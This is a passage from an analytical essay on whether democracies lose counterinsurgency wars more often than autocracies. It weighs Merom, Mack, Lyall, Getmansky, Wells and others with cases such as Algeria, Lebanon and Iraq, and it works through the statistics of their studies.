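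In the French case, dependence on society mattered most through the witnesses, many of whom were conscripts and reservists. An army of professionals and legionnaires might have kept the secret longer. One collection contained letters from 71 soldiers describing what they had seen. In 1960 a Catholic magazine asked veterans for their worst memory of Algeria. Of the 607 who replied, 21 per cent named abuses by French forces (14 per cent torture and 7 per cent other abuses), and 20 per cent named the death of comrades. The respondents chose to take part and most were practising Catholics, so they do not represent all conscripts.

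Algeria became independent in 1962 even though the French army had been winning the war. By 1958 the army had built barriers of electric wire and minefields along the borders with Tunisia and Morocco, which kept out most of the FLN's supplies and recruits. In 1959 General Maurice Challe began clearing the countryside one sector at a time. In June 1960 the FLN commander in the region around Algiers opened talks with the French, and Ferhat Abbas, who led the movement's government in exile, told colleagues that the forces inside Algeria could not last long without fresh troops, weapons and money.

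This sequence supports only part of the theory. Merom argues that democracies fail because they cannot raise violence to the level that victory requires, but the French came close. Their army tortured and executed prisoners and moved perhaps a million people from their homes, with the government's full knowledge. Moral objections at home did not prevent this, but they made the army's success politically damaging.

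### Why de Gaulle left

Mack agrees that Massu's methods helped to set off opposition in France, but argues that French people turned against the war mainly because of the growing human, economic and political harm it did to France. Most of them had no more sympathy for the FLN than most Americans later had for the communists in Vietnam.

The economic part of that claim is weak. By Merom's figures, French spending in Algeria peaked at 2.8 per cent of GDP in 1959 and fell to 2 per cent by 1962, while the economy boomed. The human cost was real, but it was not the main subject of debate. Political costs are a better explanation. In May 1958 settlers and army officers in Algiers rose against the government in Paris. The crisis ended the Fourth Republic and returned Charles de Gaulle to power. In April 1961 a group of generals attempted a coup against him. By then the war was endangering the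 French state more than the loss of Algeria would have. Both writers can cite this as support, since Mack counts such divisions among the costs of a limited war and Merom sees a threat to democracy as the last stage of the double bind.

De Gaulle's own reasons for leaving Algeria are harder to establish. In September 1959 he offered the Algerians self-determination, and in April 1961 he said decolonisation was in France's interest because colonies were costly and bloody to hold and France itself needed renewal. The journalist Raymond Cartier and the conservative intellectual Raymond Aron had made similar arguments in 1956 and 1957. Merom cannot tell whether de Gaulle believed this or used it to win support for the withdrawal. If he believed it, he could have decided to leave without sharing the moral objections to the war, much as the technocrats in Lisbon later preferred Europe to Africa.

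The settlement gave the FLN everything it had first asked for and more. Voters in France approved it by a huge majority in April 1962, though die-hard settlers, for whom independence meant exile, fought it. The vote shows that most of the French wanted to be rid of the war, but not whether they were ashamed of it or merely tired of it. The growth of moral opposition is therefore much better documented than its effect on the outcome.

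### Lebanon and Vietnam

Israel's war in Lebanon is a clearer example of the double bind. Israel invaded in 1982 to drive out the Palestine Liberation Organisation and install a friendly government. The economist John Quiggin, in *Merom review*, attributes Israel's tactics to the public's likely refusal to accept heavy losses in a war of choice. Ariel Sharon, the defence minister, therefore relied on aircraft and artillery and left much of the ground fighting to Christian militias. In September 1982 the militias massacred Palestinians in the Sabra and Shatila refugee camps. The methods used to spare Israeli soldiers had led to brutality that outraged Israelis far beyond the peace movement.

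Quiggin judges that Israel's occupation was doomed within weeks of the massacres, but it lasted three more years, and Israel then kept a strip of southern Lebanon until 2000. If public outrage does end occupations, it can apparently take years to do so.

Merom discusses the American war in Vietnam only in the book's conclusion. The war fits the pattern of a conscript army, mounting casualties and protests at home, but is a weaker test because North Vietnam was a state with its own regular army and large supplies from abroad. Merom quotes Bui Tin, a former North Vietnamese officer, who said in 1995 that the leadership in Hanoi followed the American anti-war movement on the radio every day and that America lost "because of its democracy". His account is good evidence that the protests encouraged Hanoi, but if Mueller is right, it doesn't show that Hanoi would have given up without them.

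### Objections to Merom's theory

Arreguín-Toft (2005), in a review of Merom's *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* that shares the book's title, summarises its theory as saying that society makes the state avoid both suffering and inflicting casualties. Merom had already criticised Arreguín-Toft's 2001 article for treating the same problem inconsistently. In that article, Arreguín-Toft predicts that barbarism, or systematic violence against civilians, should defeat guerrillas, but he also warns that the strong side's public may find out and object. Merom points out that a despot has no such fear, so Arreguín-Toft's theory of strategy implicitly depends on regime type. The criticism is fair, but it addresses only half of the warning, because the article also mentions foreign intervention. A despot might well fear that, although Merom doubts that barbarism in poor countries ever provoked much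 of it.

Quiggin objects that the theory applies only to medium-sized wars, which consume roughly 0.5 to 3 per cent of GDP and a similar share of the people of military age. A democracy can fight a smaller war with the spare capacity of its professional forces and finish it before opposition forms, as the United States did in Grenada in 1983. A larger war would need a national effort that the public would not support for a distant territory. Norton's (2005) review, also titled *How Democracies Lose Small Wars* after the book, likewise notes that none of the three wars was quick or cheap.

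Merom could accept, without much damage to the theory, that it doesn't apply to states that hardly depend on society, because the theory itself implies that society has little influence over such states. The theory would then cover fewer wars than the book's title suggests, and a government can try to keep a war outside its scope by using volunteers and local troops. The United States fought in Afghanistan for twenty years with a volunteer army, which is consistent with Merom's emphasis on conscription, although it eventually withdrew.

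Quiggin also disputes that quitting is a failure. He argues that a country nearly always loses more from war than it gains, but in a dictatorship the people bear the losses while the rulers keep the loot and the glory. A democracy faces the true losses sooner, so the book should have been about how democracies "get out of Bad Wars". France would almost certainly have got better terms, including for the settlers, if it had negotiated independence before fighting. This is a good point about the national interest, and it means that democracy is a handicap only for a state that aims to hold the territory. It also leaves open why France, a democracy, spent eight years in Algeria if democracies face their losses so readily.

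Norton finds the accounts of the three wars convincing but objects to the choice of cases, since all three are defeats. Britain defeated the insurgents in Malaya in the 1950s, and Norton adds Greece in the 1940s and Central America in the 1980s and 1990s as counterexamples. The book also does not prove that brutality decided the older wars that strong powers won.

Merom set out to trace how democracies lose, not to measure how often, which partly answers the objection. His theory is also consistent with some of the successes. In El Salvador the United States sent money and a small number of advisers, so it hardly depended on its own society for soldiers. The ethnic division in Malaya fits too, because Merom allows that a democracy can win with less tolerance for casualties and brutality when its opponent is less united or less motivated.

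That last reply makes the argument hard to test. Nobody can measure where the curve lies before a war, so an analyst can always place it beyond a democracy's reach when the democracy loses and within reach when it wins. Mack's theory has the same problem, because nobody can measure the size of an occupier's interest in advance either. A study of three democratic defeats also cannot establish that autocracies do better, which is the comparison Lyall set out to make.

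## Lyall's test of democracies against autocracies

### What studies of democracies alone leave out

The claim that democracies are bad at counterinsurgency implies a comparison with other kinds of state, but Lyall points out that most of the research behind it looked only at democracies. That research could explain how democracies lose, but it could not show that they lose more often than autocracies. He calls this a no-variance design because the supposed cause, democracy, is present in every case.

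The comparison needs a quantity that statisticians call attributable risk, the difference between two rates of defeat:

attributable risk = P(defeat | democracy) − P(defeat | autocracy)

Here P(defeat | democracy) is the probability that a counterinsurgent loses, given that it is a democracy. If democracies lose 40 per cent of their wars against insurgents and autocracies lose 20 per cent, the attributable risk is 20 percentage points, and the critics of democracy are right. If autocracies instead lose 60 per cent, the attributable risk is minus 20 points, and the critics are wrong because autocracies lose more often. Details about Algeria or Vietnam cannot settle which is true, because they are evidence only about how democracies fare.

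Comparing the two rates directly could still mislead, because occupation confounds the comparison. In Lyall's data, democracies were occupiers in 54 per cent of their wars and other states in 33 per cent. He attributes this gap partly to state capacity, because many autocracies are weak states that face rebellions at home.

Suppose, for illustration, that occupiers lose half their wars and governments fighting at home lose a quarter, whatever their regime type. Democracies would then lose 38.5 per cent of their wars and other states about 33 per cent, a gap of about 5 points that arises only because democracies fight a larger share of their wars as occupiers.

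By the same arithmetic, occupation alone can explain a gap in defeat rates of at most 21 points, because the two groups differ by 21 points in how often they were occupiers. The gap would be that large only if every occupier lost and no home government did. A larger gap would need another cause as well, and the date is an obvious candidate. Few states were democracies in the nineteenth century, when most insurgents lost, and democracies did much of their fighting in a period when every kind of state was doing badly.

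### The data and the matched pairs

Lyall used the list of 286 insurgencies that he had compiled with Isaiah Wilson, an American army officer. To qualify, a war had to cause at least 1,000 battle deaths, with at least 100 casualties on each side, and the rebels had to fight as guerrillas. The minimum for each side excludes massacres of people who could not fight back.

The threshold also excludes rebellions that governments crushed or bought off early. If a democracy gave in after a few hundred deaths, that conflict would not be on the list, so the data cannot show whether democracies concede before a serious war develops.

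Coding outcomes by political concessions suits the question because it counts a war as a loss when a democracy wins the battles but gives up the territory. It also puts a withdrawal like Britain's from Aden in the same category as a defeat in which rebels overthrow the government.

Democracy is harder to code than defeat. A researcher who uses the Polity score has to decide where on the scale democracy begins, and moving that cut-off reclassifies states in the middle. The score also describes politics in the home country, so it rates France in the 1950s as a democracy, although the votes of Algerian Muslims counted for far less than those of settlers. Scoring home politics is the right choice for testing Merom's theory, which concerns what citizens at home will tolerate.

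Lyall therefore repeated the analysis with six measures of democracy. If only one had produced an effect, a reader could have attributed it to that measure's cut-off for democracy. But the six measures overlap heavily and describe the same wars, so their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among six separate studies would be.

Matching produced 84 pairs of wars and discarded autocracies' wars that resembled none fought by a democracy. The comparison therefore covers only the kinds of war that democracies fight. It is narrower than an assessment of autocracies in general, but closer to what a democratic government would want to know.

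### How much a null result rules out

Lyall found no statistically significant relationship between democracy and the outcome of counterinsurgency wars. Democracies' wars also lasted about as long, on average, as autocracies' wars.

In an earlier analysis of the same list, Lyall and Wilson reported partial support for the argument that democracies are worse at counterinsurgency because of their regime type. That support disappeared once Lyall compared similar cases, as one would expect if confounding had produced it.

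A rough calculation shows how large an effect the test could have missed. If about four in ten of the wars in each group ended in defeat, then with 84 wars per group the standard error of the difference between the two rates is about 7.6 percentage points, and the 95 per cent confidence interval extends about 15 points in each direction. Even if the observed rates were equal, democracy could still raise the chance of defeat from 40 to 55 per cent, or lower it to 25.

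A government that learned its political system raised its risk of losing by 15 percentage points would want to reconsider the war. But the interval leaves little room for a difference of 30 or 40 points, so the test is strong evidence against the claim that democracies are uniquely prone to defeat, if the claim means a difference that large. It is only weak evidence against a modest difference.

It would be hard to gather enough data to settle the matter. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true difference of 10 percentage points, a researcher would need roughly 380 wars fought by democracies and 380 by autocracies. That is more than 750 in all, and Lyall had 286.

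Matching states on power and terrain is sensible because both are mostly fixed before a war starts. The case for matching on mechanisation is less clear. On Merom's account, a democracy that fears casualties will use machines where an autocracy might use men. If mechanised armies then lose more often, democracy contributes to defeat partly by increasing mechanisation, and comparing equally mechanised armies would hide that part of its effect.

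The same problem affects occupation if democracies fight abroad partly because they are democracies. Comparing occupiers with each other shows whether a democracy does worse than an autocracy in a similar war, but not whether becoming a democracy would improve or worsen a state's overall record, which also depends on the wars it would start and the rebellions it would avoid.

### Democracies' shorter defeats

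Some of the matched data fits poorly with the conclusion that democracy makes no difference. In the wars that counterinsurgents lost, democracies fought for 51.5 months on average and autocracies for 85. After 1945 the gap was wider, 55 months against 121. This looks very much like the impatience that Katzenbach attributed to states with legislatures.

Lyall also estimated hazard models, in which the difference was not statistically significant. A gap of nearly three years can be statistically insignificant because the defeats are few and their lengths vary enormously. If the matched set contained 30 defeats on each side and wars ended at a constant rate, the ratio of the two averages, 1.65, would be an estimate of the hazard ratio, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from about 1.0 to 2.7. The data would be barely consistent with no difference, but also consistent with democracies' losing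 wars ending at more than twice the rate of autocracies'.

A few very long wars can also raise an average considerably. Eritrean rebels fought Ethiopia for about thirty years before winning independence. If 40 autocratic defeats averaged 85 months, removing one thirty-year war would lower the average to 78 months.

A deeper weakness is that the comparison covers only wars that ended in defeat. The two groups' wars lasted about equally long overall, so if a third of each group's wars were defeats, democracies' wins and draws must have taken about 17 months longer than autocracies' to offset their shorter defeats. Voters who tire of every war would not produce that pattern, but governments that abandon hopeless wars early and persist with promising ones might. The pattern could also be due to chance.

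The gap remains despite all this. Democracies probably do not lose much more often than autocracies, but they may well lose sooner, though Lyall's data are too thin to settle the second point. The timing matters to insurgents, because a group that can survive for five years but not for ten would much rather fight an opponent that gives up after four and a half.

### What did predict defeat

Three variables predicted defeat well in these models, though regime type did not. Counterinsurgents lost more often when they were occupiers, when the insurgents had outside support, and when the counterinsurgent's army was highly mechanised. Lyall and Wilson reported the same three patterns in their earlier article. They found no support for the popular belief that mountains and other rough terrain favour insurgents.

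Outside support is the least surprising of these. Weapons, money and a refuge across the border let insurgents survive setbacks that would otherwise destroy them. The FLN came closest to defeat after the French had sealed Algeria's borders. But foreign governments also prefer to back rebels who have a chance of winning, so some of the correlation must come from that preference.

The link between occupation and defeat needs some care too, because Lyall designed the matching to make democracies comparable with autocracies, not occupiers with governments fighting at home. Those two groups differ in their distance from the war, when they fought and the sort of enemy they attract. The link is an ordinary correlation with some adjustments, and it deserves a matched test of its own. It fits the case histories well, though, and of the findings in these articles it has the most bearing on why strong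 powers lose.

### Mechanisation

Lyall and Wilson argue that mechanisation is the main reason states began to lose to insurgents after the First World War. Nineteenth-century armies lived largely off the land. Their soldiers had to find food, fodder and guides, so they dealt with local people every day, often brutally, and learned who was who. Modern armies bring their supplies with them. Their soldiers live on bases and travel in vehicles, and a large share of them maintain those vehicles.

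Such an army knows less about the people around it, so it finds it harder to tell insurgents from everyone else. It arrests, kills and rewards the wrong people. Villagers who have not taken sides then find that staying out of the insurgency does not protect them and helping the army earns them nothing, so some of them join the insurgents.

The mechanisation argument fits the timing of the decline in state victories. It also explains why great powers do not outperform weaker states by more, since the richest armies have the most vehicles. But almost no army had motor vehicles before 1914 and nearly all did by 1950, and over the same years nationalism spread through the colonies, cheap automatic weapons became common, and superpowers began to finance each other's enemies. The long-run decline is not enough to separate the effects of these changes, so the case for mechanisation has to rest on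 differences between modern armies.

Even there the measure is coarse, because it covers a state's whole army, and the force that fights the insurgents may be quite different. France had a modern European army in the 1950s, but many of its best troops in Algeria hunted guerrillas on foot.

Lyall and Wilson dealt with this by comparing two American divisions in Iraq in 2003 and 2004. The 4th Infantry Division, built around tanks and armoured troop carriers, occupied the area around Tikrit. The 101st Airborne Division, whose infantry arrive by helicopter and then walk, occupied Mosul and the surrounding north. Both belonged to the same army and faced an insurgency that began in the same year. They conclude that the 101st's soldiers had more contact with residents, which gave them better information and let them use force more selectively.

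The comparison removes many differences between countries and eras, but the two divisions differed in more than their vehicles. Tikrit was Saddam Hussein's home region and had lost more than most places from his fall, while Mosul was more mixed. The 101st also had an unusual commander, David Petraeus, who later oversaw the army's new counterinsurgency manual, and Wilson had served as the division's chief planner. A much smaller force replaced the 101st early in 2004, and that November insurgents overran many of Mosul's police stations. This may mean that the 101st's methods had been working, or only that it had more soldiers.

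Later work on Iraq has complicated the argument. Van Wie's *Rethinking Counterinsurgent Force Design and Employment* summarises two studies written with Jacob Walden. One tracked American and British units by district and month from 2004 to 2008 and used unit rotations to compare light forces with heavy ones. It found that mechanised units caused fewer civilian casualties than units on foot, which probably spared hundreds of Iraqis. The difference matters because ground forces were responsible for 62 per cent of the incidents in which the coalition harmed civilians.

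Van Wie and Walden's explanation is that armour gives soldiers more time. A soldier on foot who comes under fire has to shoot back at once, and may call in artillery or helicopters. A crew behind armour can wait while its commander checks the target, and its stabilised gun is more likely to hit that target. But the insurgents in Iraq mostly lacked modern anti-tank missiles, and a crew facing a better-armed enemy would have less time.

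This finding weakens one step in Lyall and Wilson's argument, that vehicles lead to civilian harm, but does not refute their conclusion, which was about defeat. Marius Mehrl's analysis of many conflicts between 1986 and 2016, which Van Wie also describes, found no significant relationship between mechanisation and the civilian casualties that governments cause. The benefit in Iraq may therefore have depended on those particular armies, their training and their rules for opening fire.

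The other study looked at how units operated. Its main case is an American armoured brigade that arrived in Ramadi in 2006, when insurgents controlled most of the city and launched close to 100 attacks a day. The brigade cleared neighbourhoods with its tanks, then set up 12 outposts among the residents and sent more of its soldiers out on foot. Violence fell steadily over nine months. Van Wie concludes that what a force does matters more than its equipment, and that armour is most useful early on, when the insurgents are strong.

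Sunni tribal leaders in Ramadi also turned against al-Qaeda in the same months, and nobody can say how far violence would have fallen without them. Either way, the tribes gave the Americans the local information that Lyall and Wilson think mechanised armies lack. This later work supports their claim that a counterinsurgent needs such information, but weakens their claim that vehicles prevent an army from getting it, because soldiers can dismount.

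### Why occupiers lose

The link between occupation and defeat has several possible explanations. The data cannot show which are correct, because they record only whether a counterinsurgent was an occupier.

Nationalism is the most familiar. People who might put up with a bad government of their own will fight a foreign one. In *Occupational Hazards*, Edelstein (2004) studied 24 military occupations since the Napoleonic Wars and found that an occupation generally has to last a long time to succeed, because rebuilding a state is slow, but that the longer it lasts, the more nationalist resistance it provokes. In a 2008 book with the same title, Edelstein extended the count to 26 occupations and judged only seven successful.

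That is a poor record, but it does not measure the same thing as Lyall's data. Edelstein left out colonies, annexations and United Nations missions, so his count excludes French Algeria and most other imperial wars on the list of insurgencies. It includes the occupations of Germany and Japan after 1945, where there was no insurgency. It also has no comparison group of governments ruling their own people. Both sets of evidence indicate that foreign rule is difficult, and that finding is more credible because they cover such different cases.

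The German and Japanese successes also suggest that hostility to a foreign ruler is not automatic. Edelstein attributes these successes to unusual geopolitical circumstances. Both populations feared the Soviet Union, which made an American garrison more acceptable to them.

Another explanation is that occupiers know too little about the people they govern. Foreign soldiers seldom speak the language or know which families are feuding, and they go home just as they begin to learn. Occupation would then be harmful for the same reason that Lyall and Wilson think mechanisation is, and the remedies would be similar, such as longer tours and local recruits. Algeria is hard to explain this way. France had been there for more than a century and could consult both settlers and Algerian soldiers, yet it left a war that its army had been winning.

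That outcome fits better with the freedom to leave. In the model of staying or leaving, nationalism and ignorance both lower p, the chance that the insurgency will collapse. The freedom to leave affects V, the value the occupier places on that collapse compared with going home. An occupier with a low V may withdraw from a war it is winning.

The three explanations can all be true of the same war, and in Vietnam they probably were. But they have different implications for a foreign ruler with no home country, which would face the same resentment and be just as ignorant, but would not have the same reason to leave.

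Any explanation must also account for the great powers' victories before the First World War, many of them in colonies or territories they were colonising. Britain could have left Burma in 1886 about as easily as it left Aden in 1967, so the freedom to leave cannot explain why great powers later won less often, unless something else gave later occupiers more reason to leave. Nationalism and mechanisation are better explanations because both increased over the period.

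MacDonald (2013), in *Retribution Must Succeed Rebellion*, rejects theories that blame the structure and doctrine of counterinsurgent armies, as well as those that point to deadlier or more highly motivated insurgents. He instead looks for the origins of counterinsurgency failure in the colonial period. If the colonial victories in the list of 286 wars depended on conditions peculiar to colonial conquest, they are a misleading baseline, and some of the apparent decline in armies' skill or growth in rebels' strength is a change in the kind of war that states were fighting.

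### What the null result means for Merom and Mack

Lyall's result contradicts Merom's claim that democracies are at a disadvantage, at least if the handicap is large and applies to democracies in general.

Merom's theory covers only modern democracies that rely on their own citizens to fight wars of choice, so a list that starts in 1800 and includes democracies fighting at home, or with volunteers and colonial troops, will dilute any effect he predicts. An average near zero could also hide two opposite effects, if democratic armies lose some wars through restraint and win others because restraint brings them informers and defectors. But defending the theory this way would limit it to a particular subset of wars, and someone would have to define that subset in advance and show that democracies do worse within it. The comparison after 1945 comes closest to the period Merom has in mind. It shows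 that democracies lose sooner, which is a weaker finding than that they lose more often.

Mack's theory fits Lyall's results much better, because it explains defeat by the structure of the conflict and applies to closed regimes as well. If he is right, occupation should predict defeat, and regime type should add little once occupation is controlled for, which is roughly what Lyall found.

The finding that occupiers tend to lose is what Mack would have expected, but it is not evidence for his particular mechanism, in which domestic political divisions force the withdrawal. Nationalism and poor local knowledge also predict that occupiers will lose. Testing Mack's mechanism would require data on how divided each occupier's politics were, and the dataset has no variable for this.

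Mack also accepted that a government can slow the spread of opposition by hiding a war from its public. If he is right, democracies should lose about as often as autocracies in similar wars but decide to leave somewhat earlier. The averages of 51.5 months for democracies and 85 months for autocracies are consistent with this, but too uncertain to confirm it.

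## What later studies found about selection and the price of quitting

Eighteen years before Lyall, Engelhardt's *Democracies, Dictatorships and Counterinsurgency* (1992) reached a similar conclusion with a simpler method. Engelhardt read the histories of 25 wars that ten countries had fought against insurgents since 1945. Five of the countries were democracies (the United States, Britain, France, Israel and India) and five were not (the Soviet Union, China, Portugal before its 1974 coup, Cuba and South Africa).

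Engelhardt judged each war by whether the state achieved the goal it had at the start. Malaya and Kenya therefore count as British successes although both became independent, because in his reading Britain meant to hand them over to friendly governments. That reading is generous for Kenya, where British officials in 1952 expected to rule for many more years. By this standard, democracies succeeded in 6 of their 16 wars (37.5 per cent) and the other states in 3 of 9 (33 per cent).

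There are too few wars to show that the two groups perform equally well. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the difference extends almost 40 points in each direction. Britain had four of the democracies' six successes, and the other democracies won only two of their nine wars. Among the non-democracies, Portugal's three failures in Africa all followed from the same coup.

By the figures in Engelhardt's table, democracies lost about 550 soldiers on average in the seven wars they won or partly won, and about 12,700 in the eight defeats with known losses. (The article gives averages of 639 and 14,508 because it divides each total by one war too few.) Indochina, Algeria and Vietnam account for nearly all of the gap. The other five defeats averaged slightly under 500 deaths, fewer than the successes, so the gap is weak evidence that democracies win only when they lose few soldiers.

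Autocracies won some wars despite very heavy losses. The Soviet Union lost at least 20,000 soldiers in the Baltic states after 1945, and China lost at least 40,000 in Tibet. Engelhardt concludes that autocracies can accept heavier casualties than democracies, even though they win no more often. But the Soviet Union and China were both absorbing neighbouring territory that they intended to keep, so the high stakes could explain their persistence just as well as autocracy does.

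### The insurgencies that never start

In *You Can't Win If You Don't Fight*, Anna Getmansky compares research on war outcomes, which covers only conflicts that became wars, to a trial of vitamin C that covers only patients in hospital with flu. Even if the patients who take the vitamin die as often as the rest, it may still help by stopping people from catching flu or from becoming ill enough to need a hospital.

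Suppose 100 democracies and 100 autocracies each contain a group with a grievance, and a group rebels only if it sees at least a 40 per cent chance of success. If 10 of the democracies and 20 of the autocracies look that weak, there will be 30 wars in which the governments have roughly similar odds of winning. The outcomes of these wars will show no advantage for democracy, even though democracies were half as likely to be vulnerable.

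Getmansky therefore studied every country with more than a million people from 1950 to 2007, including years of peace, and counted conflicts with as few as 25 deaths in a year. She matched democracies with non-democracies on income, urbanisation, oil, ethnic and religious divisions, and several other features.

Her clearest result concerns the size of the winning coalition, the people whose support a leader must keep to stay in office. A leader cannot afford private favours for everyone in a large coalition, so public goods such as roads and schools are a cheaper way to keep its support. In any given year, countries with large coalitions were about half as likely as similar countries with small ones to see an insurgency begin (risk ratio 0.51, 95 per cent confidence interval 0.3 to 0.8). When she measured democracy by the Polity score instead, the estimated effect was about two-thirds as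 large and less certain. Legislatures and courts that constrain the leader had no detectable effect on whether insurgencies began or how they ended, which counts against the idea that such institutions severely weaken a government at war.

Once an insurgency had begun, no measure of democracy was significantly related to a government's chance of victory in the matched data. Getmansky expected this, because a government that knows it is weak will make a deal, and rebels will avoid fighting a government that looks strong. For the Polity measure, however, the estimate pointed towards fewer victories for democracies, and its confidence interval only just included zero, so the result does not rule out a substantial handicap. Matching also removed the United States from the comparison of outbreaks, because no autocracy resembled it closely enough.

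Getmansky leaves out foreign interventions because states enter them differently. The Vietnam War appears in her data only as the Saigon government's war. A few colonial wars remain, including Malaya, but her results are weak evidence about occupiers. Good schools in the home country give people under occupation no reason to accept a foreign army. An occupier also usually chooses whether to go in, so selection could work in the opposite direction. If democracies occupy only places that look easy to hold, they could match the record of autocracies despite being worse at counterinsurgency.

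### How an average can hide an effect

Democracy might also matter only in combination with political inclusion, meaning how far a state gives its various groups a share in politics. In *Democracy, Inclusion and Failure in Counterinsurgency*, Asal, Deloughery and Sin (2016) found that neither competitive democratic procedures nor inclusion affected success against insurgents by itself, but states that had both were much less likely to succeed.

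Statisticians call this an interaction. Let D be 1 for a democracy and 0 for an autocracy, and let I be 1 for an inclusive state and 0 for an exclusive one. With invented numbers, an interaction without separate effects looks like this:

success rate = 50% − 30% × D × I

The last term is zero unless both D and I are 1, so inclusive democracies succeed 20 per cent of the time and all other states 50 per cent. If a third of democracies are inclusive, democracies as a group succeed 40 per cent of the time. A test like Lyall's, with 84 wars on each side, would probably miss that 10-point gap, even though the inclusive democracies are at a 30-point disadvantage.

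Asal and colleagues attribute the result to norms, arguing that inclusive democracies are less willing to be as ruthless as victory requires. This explanation assumes that ruthlessness works. An inclusive democracy may instead prefer to settle with people it regards as fellow citizens, in which case its failure to suppress them is partly a choice. The result is also an interaction between two characteristics, which takes more data to estimate than a simple effect, and researchers could try many such pairs, so it needs confirmation on other lists of wars. It is hard to apply to occupiers, which can include every group at home while giving the people they occupy no vote.

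### How many casualties occupiers accept

Wells (2016), in *Casualties, regime type and the outcomes of wars of occupation*, studies only occupiers. Using wars from 1800 to 2005, he finds that democracies lose no more often than autocracies but consistently abandon these wars at significantly lower casualty levels.

In *Why Democratic Occupiers Struggle*, written for a wider audience, Wells explains that the data cover 70 wars. He divides an occupier's casualties by the total forces it deployed and uses models to estimate the chance of victory at different ratios. A democracy's chance falls below 50 per cent at a ratio between 5 and 25 per cent, depending on the model. For an autocracy, the figure is between 25 and 75 per cent. An occupier that deployed 100,000 soldiers would reach even odds after 5,000 to 25,000 casualties if it were a democracy, and after 25,000 to 75,000 if it were an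 autocracy.

Wells concludes that democracies tend to withdraw well before they lose the ability to fight, while autocracies are much more likely to continue until they can no longer field an effective army. In his explanation, opposition politicians cite casualties to argue that the war is not worth fighting, and leaders have to change course or lose office.

Heavy casualties are also a sign of losing, so an occupier may leave because they have shown it that the insurgents are strong, which would produce the same curve in the data. This alone would not explain why the curve differs between regimes, but differences in the kinds of war they fought might. If autocracies more often occupied territory next to their own, as the Soviet Union did in the Baltic states, they would have had more reason to accept losses whatever their political system. The ranges are also wide, so the direction of the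 difference is more credible than its size.

Four well-known defeats show much less contrast. The deaths in this table are Engelhardt's figures, and the size of each force is its approximate peak.

| Occupier and war | Soldiers killed | Peak force | Killed as share of peak force |
|---|---|---|---|
| France in Algeria | 20,386 | 400,000 | 5% |
| Portugal in Africa | 13,000 | 150,000 | 9% |
| United States in Vietnam | 58,022 | 540,000 | 11% |
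| Soviet Union in Afghanistan | 13,310 | 115,000 | 12% |

These ratios are not directly comparable with Wells's, because casualties normally include the wounded and armies replace their soldiers during a war. They can still be compared with each other, and the two dictatorships' ratios are close to those of the two democracies. The Soviet Union also still had an army that could have kept fighting when it withdrew from Afghanistan. Four defeats are too few to refute a pattern across 70 wars, but they suggest that it depends heavily on less familiar cases, perhaps including some from the nineteenth century.

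### How democracies can quit earlier without losing more often

Democracies can give up at lower casualties without losing more often if their casualties rise more slowly or the insurgents they fight collapse sooner.

A simple model makes this precise. Suppose an occupier gives up when its casualty ratio reaches a breaking point, k. The ratio rises by r each year, so the occupier can last k/r years. Meanwhile the insurgents collapse at a constant hazard, h. The occupier loses if they survive until it reaches its breaking point, and the chance of that is

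P(defeat) = e^(−h × k/r)

Two occupiers with very different values of k will lose equally often as long as h × k/r is the same for both.

Lyall's average times to defeat, 51.5 months for democracies and 85 months for autocracies, can stand in for k/r. The midpoints of Wells's two ranges, 15 and 50 per cent, can serve as rough breaking points, although they are actually the points at which the odds of victory are even. If each kind of occupier loses 40 per cent of its wars, the other values can be calculated from these figures.

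| | Democracy | Autocracy |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking point (k) | 15% | 50% |
| Years until the occupier gives up (k/r) | 4.3 | 7.1 |
| Yearly rise in the casualty ratio (r) | 3.5 points | 7.1 points |
| Yearly hazard of insurgent collapse (h) | 0.21 | 0.13 |

The democracy loses soldiers half as fast as the autocracy, and the insurgents it fights collapse at about 1.65 times the rate of those fighting the autocracy. Both differences are plausible because democracies tend to be richer and can buy better medical care and protective equipment. They may also choose weaker opponents. Insurgents need to inflict fewer casualties to defeat such an occupier, but they have more trouble inflicting them.

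The model fits victories less well. It implies that democracies' successful wars last about 22 months on average and autocracies' about 36, because a democracy that has not won early gives up. Yet in Lyall's matched data, democracies' wins and draws seem to have taken longer than autocracies'. His pairs include wars at home as well as occupations, which could explain some of the mismatch. If they don't, the assumption of a fixed breaking point is too simple. If democracies instead persist with wars that look promising, the number of casualties at which they quit other wars does not measure how many they could bear.

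### When accountability prolongs a war

In Wells's account, opposition politicians push a leader towards withdrawal. *Forever wars* (Linebarger and Enterline, 2023) finds that they can have the opposite effect. In foreign interventions between 1975 and 2009 in support of governments fighting civil wars, the intervening state was less likely to end its support early when the opposition controlled its legislature.

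Their explanation is that most citizens know little about a distant war but care whether their leader is competent. A withdrawal gives the opposition evidence of failure, which it can exploit more easily if it controls the legislature. A leader may therefore continue a futile intervention to avoid admitting defeat.

One of their opening examples fits this argument badly. President Trump sent 4,000 more troops to Afghanistan in 2017 despite wanting to leave, but his own party controlled both houses of Congress. President Biden's withdrawal in 2021 fits better, since his party narrowly controlled both houses. Support for a friendly government is also easier to scale down than direct rule, so the result may not apply to every occupation. Still, it gives a reason to doubt that accountability always shortens wars, because an opposition that pushes a leader to leave when it wants the war to end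 can also give the leader a reason to stay if it is waiting to assign blame for defeat.

Democracies also appear to fight longer when they regard the territory as part of their homeland. In *Why Democracies Fight Longer Ethno-Territorial Wars*, Horowitz studied wars between 1944 and 2019 in which an ethnic group fought for its own region within a state. In a sample of 51 such wars, those that began under highly authoritarian governments ended at 6.8 times the rate of those that began under democracies. Wars that began under regimes between the two ended at about 2.7 times the rate for democracies.

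Horowitz considers three reasons why regime type might affect how long these wars last. Authoritarian states might win faster, democracies might tolerate war costs less, and democratic leaders might find it harder to make concessions. The second has the least support, because it would make democracies' wars shorter, and they were not. The third has the most, because authoritarian states were more likely to end these wars by agreement. A dictator can grant a region autonomy without facing voters who see it as a betrayal of the nation.

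The exact multiples deserve little weight because there are so few wars. Regimes also change during long wars. Burma was a democracy when its war with its Karen minority began in 1949, but it had stopped being one by 1962, and the war lasted until 2012. When Horowitz excluded the years after such changes, the difference between regimes grew.

These wars exclude colonial territories that the ruling state did not consider part of its homeland. The contrast with Wells therefore supports Mack's emphasis on stakes. Voters may refuse the sacrifices needed to hold a territory they see as distant, but may punish a leader for giving up one they see as part of their own country. The British government faced some of both reactions in Northern Ireland. A democracy's patience may thus depend on how its public regards the territory, which a Polity score does not measure.

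### Long wars between states

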